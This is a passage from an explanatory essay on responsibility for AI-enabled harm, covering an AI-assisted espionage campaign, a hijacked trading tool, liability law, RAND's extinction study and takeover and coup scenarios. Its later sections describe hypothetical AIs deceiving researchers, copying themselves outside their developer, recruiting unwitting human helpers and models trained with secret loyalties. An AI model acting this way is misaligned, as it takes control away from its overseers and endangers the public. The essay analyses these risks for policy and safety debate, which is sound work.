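This changes who could have stopped the attack. The spies of 2025 were Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic could watch their accounts and ban them. A developer monitoring Binance's tool for misuse would probably have seen requests from a legitimate customer. Binance was in a better position to stop the attack because it decided what the tool could reach and who could give it instructions. The theft also complicates the delegated access version of the objection. The hijacker gained whatever power Binance had given the tool, so a company deciding how much access to grant has to consider thieves as well as its own staff.

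The size of the AI's contribution is less clear. Greig notes that the tactics resemble dozens of earlier North Korean attacks, and Binance had stopped 57 other attempts that year. The thieves might have found a way to the money without the tool. Binance also lost time during the theft because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke access, a failing that has little to do with AI.

### When a crime cuts off the supplier's liability

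The spies and the thieves are the obvious people to blame, but a court is unlikely to make them pay, so a victim may sue whoever supplied the means. That claim fails under the traditional rule, which treats a third person's deliberate crime as a superseding cause. Hart and Honoré similarly thought that a free choice breaks the causal chain.

The leading American case, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), closely resembles the story of Anne, who spilled gasoline, and Bob, who lit it. A railroad's tank car derailed and gasoline ran into the street. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but other evidence suggested that he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had lit the gasoline on purpose, because it had no duty to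 expect a crime.

Courts now make a large exception, under which a crime does not end the supplier's liability if the risk of such a crime was part of what made the supplier's conduct careless. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. Florida's supreme court held that she could recover damages from the store. The shooting was free and deliberate, but the risk that he would hurt somebody was the reason not to sell him a gun.

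An AI developer's position falls between these two cases. The clerk could see that one customer was dangerous, while a developer sees millions of accounts and knows only that some of their owners are criminals. As evidence about an account accumulates, the developer's position becomes more like the clerk's.

Suppose a company the spies broke into had sued Anthropic. Anthropic had already published cases of criminals hacking with Claude, so it could hardly call this crime unforeseeable. The plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness. Anthropic could answer that it had trained Claude to refuse, detected the campaign on its own, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and warning the targets. The dispute would then be about whether those precautions were good enough, and the superseding-cause rule would matter little. Section 1714.46 would matter even less, because Anthropic would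 be blaming the spies, not Claude's autonomy.

### The causal link in three American laws

Legislators have tried to write this link into statutes about the most advanced models, with different wording each time.

| Law | Status | Wording of the causal link | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
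| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | "caused or materially enabled" | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect January 2027 | "materially contribute" | Same as SB 53 |

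California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. An early draft, reproduced by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to an advanced model. The final text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), dropped that phrase but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges were expected to apply something like a but-for test, considering whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though an analysis by the California Legislature quotes him agreeing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

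SB 53, the narrower law that followed, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses "materially contribute" to define which risks count as catastrophic, not to assign liability after a disaster. In ordinary English, something can contribute materially to a harm that would have happened without it, so the phrase is probably looser than "materially enabled."

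The first version of RAISE attributed harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a criminal, to the developer only under three conditions, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the harm had to be one that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or lessened. These conditions were close to the modern tort rule.

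New York has since removed that clause. The governor had signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it at once, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The amending law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53. New York now has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

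The deletion has a limited effect. Both versions let developers argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, and neither lets victims sue under the act. The ordinary tort rules about deliberate crimes still apply when victims sue for negligence.

The new definition's treatment of human oversight may matter more. A cyberattack counts under SB 53 and the amended RAISE only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," or has evaded its developer's or user's control. The operators in the espionage campaign reviewed Claude's work and approved its next steps. If a similar attack caused $2 billion in damage, a developer could argue that the criminals' supervision took it outside the definition. A regulator could reply that a few minutes of approval is not meaningful oversight. SB 1047 had no such condition for attacks on critical infrastructure.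 SB 53 and the amended RAISE do cover expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, however closely people direct it.

### Europe's product liability directive

European Union states must apply new product liability rules from December 9, 2026. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Some states are late, and Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

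Under Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's act helped cause the damage, though the maker may try to recover money from that person. The maker therefore remains liable even when the other person freely chose to commit a crime.

Article 10 makes causation easier to prove. Courts must presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must also presume it if the victim shows that it is likely. The maker may rebut either presumption.

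If a hacker exploits a security flaw in the AI that controls a hospital's drug pumps and a patient is injured, the patient has a strong claim against the maker of that AI, because the flaw was a defect. If the pumps' AI had no defect and the hacker used a general-purpose model to plan the attack, the patient would have to show that the model was defective. That is difficult if the model did what its user asked, although weak safeguards might count as a defect. The directive is therefore likely to help victims more when criminals break in through an AI, as at Binance, than when they use one to help with the attack.

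It would not have helped Binance, however, because only individuals can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the rules cover harm to people but not money lost by an AI agent. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and its lawmakers are divided over reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Marginal contribution

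However a law is worded, causal responsibility for an attack often depends on the model's marginal contribution. This is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker would achieve without it, using search engines, other software and hired help.

A marginal contribution can look trivial for each attacker and still be large in total. Suppose that 5,000 groups a year try to shut down a hospital network. Each has a 0.2 percent chance of success, and each success costs $400 million. On average ten succeed, at a cost of $4 billion. A new model then raises each group's chance to 0.3 percent. The expected extra harm is:

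5,000 × (0.003 − 0.002) × $400 million = $2 billion

Five more attacks succeed each year, although the model changes the outcome for only one group in a thousand. A simple experiment would probably miss this effect. If 100 people attempted a realistic simulation with the model and 100 without it, the expected number of successes would be 0.3 with the model and 0.2 without it, so most likely nobody would succeed. Testers therefore have to measure progress on separate steps of an attack and estimate the rest.

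Courts would have trouble too. Suppose the developer was careless and the victims of all 15 attacks sue, but no one can tell which five attacks depended on the model. For each victim, the probability that the model made the difference is one third. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 15 would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for $2 billion of harm.

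The result reverses if the model more than doubles the chance of success. At 0.5 percent, 25 attacks succeed, 15 of them because of the model. Each victim can show a 60 percent probability that the model made the difference, so all 25 could win, and the developer would also pay for the ten attacks that would have happened anyway. Chockler and Halpern's method for the farmer's insecticide avoids both results. In the first case it would charge the developer a third of each of the 15 losses, or exactly $2 billion in total. A regulator acting before the harm has an easier task because it doesn't have to identify which five attacks succeeded because of the model.

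The calculation so far assumes the number of attackers stays the same. If the model also encouraged 1,000 new groups to try, each with a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding, it would add another three attacks and $1.2 billion on average.

Defenders can use the model too, which is Anthropic's main argument for continuing to release models that spies have misused. Ignoring the newcomers, if the model helped hospitals halve every attacker's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.15 percent, an average of 7.5 attacks would succeed instead of the original ten, saving $1 billion a year. But hospitals that cannot afford to repair their systems would face better-equipped attackers without this benefit, and could suffer serious losses even if losses fell on average.

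The answer also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Suppose three rival models each give the same help, and together they cause five extra attacks. Removing any one model would change nothing, so each developer could claim a marginal contribution of zero. Beckers's firing squad raises the same problem. SB 53 partly avoids it by excusing a developer only if the information is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model," so a developer cannot qualify by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

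### Whether to blame the developer

The main argument for holding developers responsible for misuse is that they can help prevent it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see patterns across many accounts, and one improvement to its safeguards applies to every user. The developer also earns money from access to the model. If it doesn't have to pay for any of the harm caused by misuse, it has less reason to spend money on prevention.

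One argument against holding developers responsible is that AI systems are general-purpose tools. Security professionals break into systems with the owners' permission, and their requests can look just like a criminal's. The spies relied mainly on open-source security software, and few people would blame its programmers for the campaign. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the terrorist group used their platforms as everyone else did. The claim was for aiding and abetting, which requires more than negligence does, but the court's worry about holding services liable for all their users' crimes applies more widely. Developers who had to pay for every misuse might refuse to help defenders at all.

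The comparison with ordinary tools becomes weaker as models do more of the work. A shop that sells screwdrivers has no reason to ask what they are for, but a locksmith should ask for some evidence that a customer lives in a house before opening its door. An agent that works for hours inside another company's network is more like the locksmith, so it is reasonable to expect its developer to make checks that nobody expects of the author of a network scanner. This supports a duty of reasonable care that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, but it doesn't support making the developer liable for every crime.

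This standard is harder to apply to open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. Researchers can inspect such a model, hospitals can use it without sending patient records to another company, and small firms depend less on a few large ones. But developers can't monitor what users do with their copies. Making developers liable for users' crimes could end open releases without stopping well-funded attackers, who can build their own models. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she was surprised that a Chinese state group had used Claude when it could have used a private system, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice.

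Critics of open release reply that nobody can ban an account or recall a copy, and that users can train the safeguards away. The *Section-By-Section Summary* of SB 1047 describes one compromise. The bill would not have required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, but they would have had to test before release whether somebody could modify the model to make it more dangerous. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for the defects.

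Once attackers can freely download a model that gives a certain kind of help, later models that give the same help add little risk. Most of the added risk then comes from the first open release, so testing and outside review of that release could prevent the most harm.

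## RAND's 2025 study of whether an AI could cause human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, examines the most extreme catastrophe scenario, in which an AI tries to kill every human being. It was one of Hiltzik's sources for his claim that nothing AI does happens entirely on its own. The spies who used Claude and the thieves who robbed Binance wanted their attacks to succeed, so no AI had to persuade them to help. An AI pursuing a catastrophe that nobody wanted would have to get help from people or do without it.

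Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, but the team doubted that such numbers help policymakers. Instead, they worked through three threats commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

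The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, so even if no scenario had refuted it, that would not have shown that people are safe.

### Three scenarios

The team considered three ways that AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads went off, Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

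Engineered disease was harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after the rest of society had collapsed. The team could not rule out extinction in this scenario or determine whether it was likely, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

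Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, even to the poles. Deliberately heating the planet much further could, and the team called this a "true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis. However, they were unclear about what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to organise a huge industrial project and hide it from international monitors.

The study also acknowledges that a determined attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Judging each threat separately may therefore make extinction seem harder to cause than it is, though a plan with more parts also has more chances to fail or be discovered.

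Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction but "not absurd" to worry about it. In all three scenarios, extinction would require an actor that was trying to cause it. The study supports Hiltzik less than his headline suggests, because the team found one scenario that might refute their hypothesis and another that they could not rule out.

### Four things an AI would need

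The study lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. The aim of doing so.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing.
4. The ability to carry on without people.

Vermeer thinks the plan would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that has all four, perhaps without meaning to.

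Two of the four concern human help at different stages. At first, the AI needs people to do things it cannot do itself. Later, as people die, power stations and data centres lose their staff, and according to the study, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down." An AI that killed its helpers before it could replace them would therefore stop running, perhaps while many people were still alive.

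The four needs are probably not independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that an AI would meet them all. An AI that was good enough at planning to deceive thousands of people would probably also be better at breaking into control systems and arranging its own power supply. If an AI had a 20 percent chance of meeting each need, multiplying would give a chance of about 1 in 600. But if every AI that met one need met all of them, the chance would be 20 percent.

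### An AI that can take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects that the study focuses on killing people when the danger is losing control to an AI. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Observatory points out that the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control of a population could take as long as it liked and use people for whatever it could not do itself. It might also hire them with stolen money.

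If this is right, the fourth need is much less of an obstacle. An AI in control could keep its human technicians alive and have them build the machines that would eventually replace them. The Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three threats RAND chose.

But the reply assumes that the AI has already taken the hardest step, which is getting an army. Germany bombed Rotterdam after the Dutch had been fighting its invasion for four days. The German army was made up of people who followed orders, and Dutch officials and police kept much of the country running during the occupation. The example shows how few deaths it can take to make a country give in to an army, but an AI would not have an army unless people or robots served it. Takeover arguments are meant to explain how an AI could get one, a question that RAND did not set out to answer in its study.

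An AI that ruled through people would also be vulnerable to strikes, sabotage and disobedience for as long as it needed those people. This resistance, which Elkus would call friction, might bring the AI down, though human dictators have held power for decades under the same conditions.

Vermeer's doubts about extinction lead him to oppose shutting down AI development. He argues that people greatly value AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures belong mostly to the institutional layer and would help whether a person or an AI started the catastrophe. They would do less against the Observatory's scenario, because an AI that already controlled a government could reverse them. Vermeer also supports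 AI safety research, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

RAND asked only about extinction, so a nuclear war that killed billions but left some survivors would not count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use words like "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser catastrophes. Two experts who both give a 10 percent chance of doom may therefore be predicting different things.

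The four needs look very different when the outcome is less than extinction. The table compares extinction with the invented blackout and with a nuclear war that begins when an AI gives leaders false information.

| Need | Extinction | Nuclear war with survivors | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing the harm | Yes | No, an error could be enough | No, the agent was trying to fix an overloaded line |
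| Control of key physical systems | Yes | No, if people launch the weapons | Yes |
| Help from people | Yes | Yes, from leaders who believe the information | Yes, but the utility had already given it access |
| Ability to carry on without people | Yes | No | No |

The fourth need does not apply because the AI doesn't have to keep running after the catastrophe it sets off. The agent in the blackout needed a working data centre for only a few minutes, and the sixty people would still have died if the data centre had failed an hour later.

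Other RAND researchers treat loss of control as a danger in itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it without requiring that the AI intend to kill people or be able to survive without them.

An AI's dependence on people could still prevent some lesser catastrophes. An AI that planned to keep running for years would have a reason not to wreck the society that repairs its servers. But that reason applies only to an AI that makes such plans and understands what it depends on, so it would not have restrained the agent in the blackout.

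### Helpers and informers

One version of the "cannot act alone" objection is that an AI physically depends on people. That dependence lowers the risk only if the human help the AI needs is hard to get.

Suppose that an AI contacts 5,000 people with a request that is obviously harmful, and that each has a 0.001 chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is:

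1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

So the AI is about 99 percent likely to find a helper, even though 999 people in 1,000 would refuse. Now suppose that each person also has a 0.001 chance of reporting the request to somebody who can stop the plan. The chance that nobody does is:

0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007

That is less than 1 percent. Contacting so many people makes it nearly certain both that somebody will help and that somebody will report the request. People who worry about AI often calculate the chance of help but leave out the chance of a report. A defender of the objection should rely on the chance of a report, because even many refusals offer little protection if nobody who refuses tells anyone.

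The AI could improve its odds by contacting people one at a time and stopping once it has enough helpers. Let h be the chance that a person helps and r the chance that a person reports. If each person does at most one of these, and the AI never runs out of people to ask, the chance of finding k helpers before the first report is:

(h / (h + r))^k

The formula's result depends on how many helpers the plan needs and how common helpers are compared with informers. People who neither help nor report do not affect it.

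| Kind of request | h | r | One helper needed | Ten helpers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Obviously harmful, but only one report in ten leads to action | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 91% | 39% |
| Seems harmless | 0.3 | 0.0001 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The first row supports the objection, at least for plans that need many knowing helpers. A conspiracy that openly recruits ten people has almost no chance if informers are as common as helpers. The second row is less reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take it seriously, because OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks earlier but did not prevent the attack. The third row describes an AI that divides its plan into separate tasks so that no helper knows what they are part of.

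These numbers are all invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for a catastrophic plan. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a news story about the plan could make everyone suspicious, or the AI could find a lie that nearly everyone believes. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI's request convinces nobody and an even chance that each person would help with probability 0.002. The average probability is still 0.001, but the chance of finding at least one helper among 5,000 people falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent. Similarly, if there is an even chance that the request makes nobody suspicious, the chance that nobody reports it rises from under 1 percent to about 50 percent.

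### Hiring people

Some AI agents already hire people for errands. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them pay people for tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop front. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median listing attracted 29 applications. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, although a person could have been directing the software. Workers saw the task but not its purpose. They also could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled nearly every requester "human," including all those that used the software channels.

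The site makes the errands in the third row of the table look feasible, but requesters have hired far fewer people than its size suggests. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, they had filled under 3 percent of the places they advertised. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at 779 listings collected on one day in May, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Almost half required somebody to act in the physical world. The listings labelled 676 requesters as human and 72 as agents or bots, though such labels are a poor guide to who was in charge. Two competing sites had almost no listings.

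Some of the hiring was also for show. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) describes a person in Budapest who earned $70 for standing in the street for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. A Hungarian artist had arranged it. Other users told reporters that they received few offers or had trouble getting paid.

These early figures come from essentially one website, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls for studies of other platforms before anyone generalises about how common abuse is. But a low number of jobs mainly shows that few agents or people have wanted this kind of help so far. The 29 applications per listing matter more for an AI looking for ten couriers.

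They also suggest putting a safeguard at the marketplace, which receives every request. A courier who doesn't know what a package is for has almost no degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense, and if she turns the job down, another applicant will probably take it. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which Mehta and Deshkumar had judged to be abusive. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after studying these ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a filter would also have to recognise harmful combinations of tasks that each look innocent, which is harder. An agent could also spread those tasks over several marketplaces.

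### An AI as a boss

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has gone beyond errands and let AI agents run businesses. The company leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access to run it. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that at a café run by Andon's agents, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help.

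Finding willing workers was evidently not very difficult, but managing them was harder. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one of the shop's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon's staff eventually told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop had not made a profit by August.

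This lends some support to Elkus's argument about friction, though Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the strongest models even then. Andon Labs also legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. The workers may have trusted the company more than they would an agent with no known owner, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily such an agent could recruit people.

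### Robots and repairs

An AI that can hire people cheaply depends less on any particular person, but it still depends on people. To meet the fourth need on RAND's list, it must have machines that can do the work themselves, including repairing one another and making spare parts.

Robots are still learning basic manual work from people. Komando (2026) reports in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that companies pay for this footage because robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet. One AI lab has offered free plumbing, electrical and air-conditioning repairs in three cities so that it can record the work with wearable sensors and train robots on the recordings (Tom's Hardware, *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*). A company whose robots could already do such repairs would have little reason to offer them for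 free.

The same efforts could later reduce AI's dependence on people. Researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots, once in use, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The researchers expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies apply them properly. A later RAND exercise, which Vermeer helped write up, involved a scenario in which an AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

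For now, AI systems need people to maintain their hardware, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone and keep running. That need offers little protection against a lesser catastrophe, which might take a few minutes of computing and a few people who don't know what they are helping with. How long AI will need people also depends on progress in robotics, so a forecast for 2100 cannot simply assume that data centres will still need human electricians.

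## Takeover scenarios: people who serve an AI's plan, and AI that replaces a leader's helpers

Most arguments that an AI could take control from people assume that people will help it, usually without meaning to. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed early versions, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In it, he estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070 and ruin its long-term prospects. His numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but they show where human choices enter the argument.

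### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith starts from the idea that an agent with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to gain power, because money, computers and influence help with most goals. He says a power-seeking AI would try to defeat the people containing it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. In the table, "strategic AI" refers to such systems.

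| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What it assumes about the AI | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | The technology gets that far | They keep funding it |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness make it more useful | Companies and governments want what it can do |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training does not reliably produce the intended goals | Deployers can be fooled, careless or in a hurry |
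| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | They misbehave in situations they meet after deployment | They deploy the systems and respond too weakly to earlier incidents |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | The systems are good at gaining and keeping power | They fail to correct the problem |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems would make poor use of the future | Nothing more |

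Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022 he had raised this estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He had little confidence in either figure. Low and high versions of his inputs gave answers from about 1 to 40 percent, and his best guess varied from 1 to 10 percent with his mood.

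Premises 2 to 5 all depend partly on what people do. Carlsmith expects people to deploy systems that did well in testing and then behave differently in situations the tests did not cover. He doesn't expect anyone to deploy a system that obviously misbehaves, because it would be useless. He compares the deployed systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than any human, who will design vaccines or military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. Even if everybody suspected that the chimpanzees might one day seize power, someone facing a pandemic or a stronger enemy would ask for their help.

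Competition makes this worse, since a developer that spends longer on safety can fall behind one that does not. Having more developers also raises the risk. If twenty could build such a system, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 36 percent chance that all twenty were. Once deployed, a system could recruit more helpers through payment, promises, persuasion or threats.

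Carlsmith also expects people to correct some of their mistakes. He thinks smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money, would probably come first and could lead to product recalls, new laws or bans. Countries have avoided cloning humans, and fewer of them have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. He gives premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false and premise 5 a 60 percent chance of being false, in large part because of hopes like these.

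The calculation therefore already includes human enablers. Suppose a critic accepts the 5 percent estimate but gives only a one-half chance that people would deploy the AI and fail to stop it. If she then cuts the estimate to 2.5 percent, she counts those people's choices twice. Carlsmith warns that adding premises tends to lower the estimate, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.

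The critic could instead argue that one of his numbers is wrong. If Elkus is right that plans usually fail because people are hard to control, the probability of premise 5 might be 10 percent, which would lower the total to about 1.3 percent. But the first two premises look much more certain in late 2026 than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and keeping his original numbers for the other four gives a total of about 10 percent, although five years of evidence should change those four as well.

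### Who helps in two stories from 2025

Carlsmith's premises are abstract, but two well-known scenarios show particular people helping an AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its research until a model called Agent-4 does most of the work. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of executives and officials votes six to four to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the successor wins the government's trust, and robot factories spread. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

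In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable hides its aims, copies itself to computers outside the company, and acquires money and human helpers. It eventually spreads a virus that causes cancer, and the survivors give it more computing power because they need its help to find treatments.

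| | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | OpenBrain, then the US government | Galvanic and its customers, then a desperate public |
| Who is deceived? | Researchers, officials and the president | Galvanic's engineers and many of Sable's helpers |
| Who is paid? | Workers who lose their jobs get generous public support, which keeps opposition down | People who carry out tasks for Sable |
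| Who races? | OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, with their governments | Galvanic and other AI companies |

Getting people in these four roles to act differently would require different changes. The committee members in *AI 2027* had been warned, so they could have stopped Agent-4 just by choosing to. Sable's helpers would first have had to find out who they were working for, and a marketplace that checked who was hiring might have helped.

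The committee's vote is the clearest human turning point. If a tie would have let the work continue, any two of the six members who voted to go on could have stopped it by switching their votes, so each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending in which the committee slows the work down. The staff confirm that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, shut it down and build models whose reasoning they can read. People survive, but the Chinese rival still builds a misaligned AI, and a very small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

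Fewer of the human choices in Yudkowsky and Soares's story would have made a difference. Sable could easily have replaced a worker who refused to help, though a plan that needs many knowing helpers risks being exposed by an informer, as the calculation about RAND's study showed. Galvanic could have prevented the plan by not training Sable or by keeping it properly isolated. Yudkowsky and Soares think another company would soon have made the same mistake, so they call for an international ban on building such systems. They put the safeguard in the institutional layer because they don't trust safeguards in the other three.

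Both stories show that a takeover with human help is conceivable, but neither can show how likely it is, since their writers decide what every human does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they are predicting the ending, not the route, much as someone can know that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. But people can predict the chess result because programs have beaten amateurs in countless games, and no such record exists for takeovers. A chess program also starts with a full set of pieces, while the "cannot act alone" objection is about how an AI would get the means to act in the first place.

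### Coups that need fewer people

Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines these cases. Unlike in the takeover stories, a human leader has the plan, and AI removes his need for other people's help.

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners put the Soviet president under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. Even an established dictator needs soldiers to shoot, officials to process the paperwork and technicians to keep the telephones working, and any of them might refuse, stall or warn somebody.

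Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 1 percent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 64 percent. But real commanders watch one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. An AI force could then help the plotters in two ways, by doing what human soldiers might refuse to do and by convincing the remaining officers that resistance is hopeless.

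Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, the most visible of which is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Soldiers ordered to act against a crowd may refuse because they have sworn an oath to a constitution or know people in the crowd. If a government replaces them with robots that obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, nobody in that chain can refuse on those grounds.

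Loyalty can also be secret. A few people at a developer could train a model to behave normally until it has a chance to help them, and then sell it to the army, the police and the civil service, who would believe it was neutral. If the developer uses the model to help train its successors, the model could pass on the loyalty even after the people who created it had left.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If one company or government office had AI far ahead of everyone else's, a handful of people there could use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. Such a gap is more likely if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large difference in ability.

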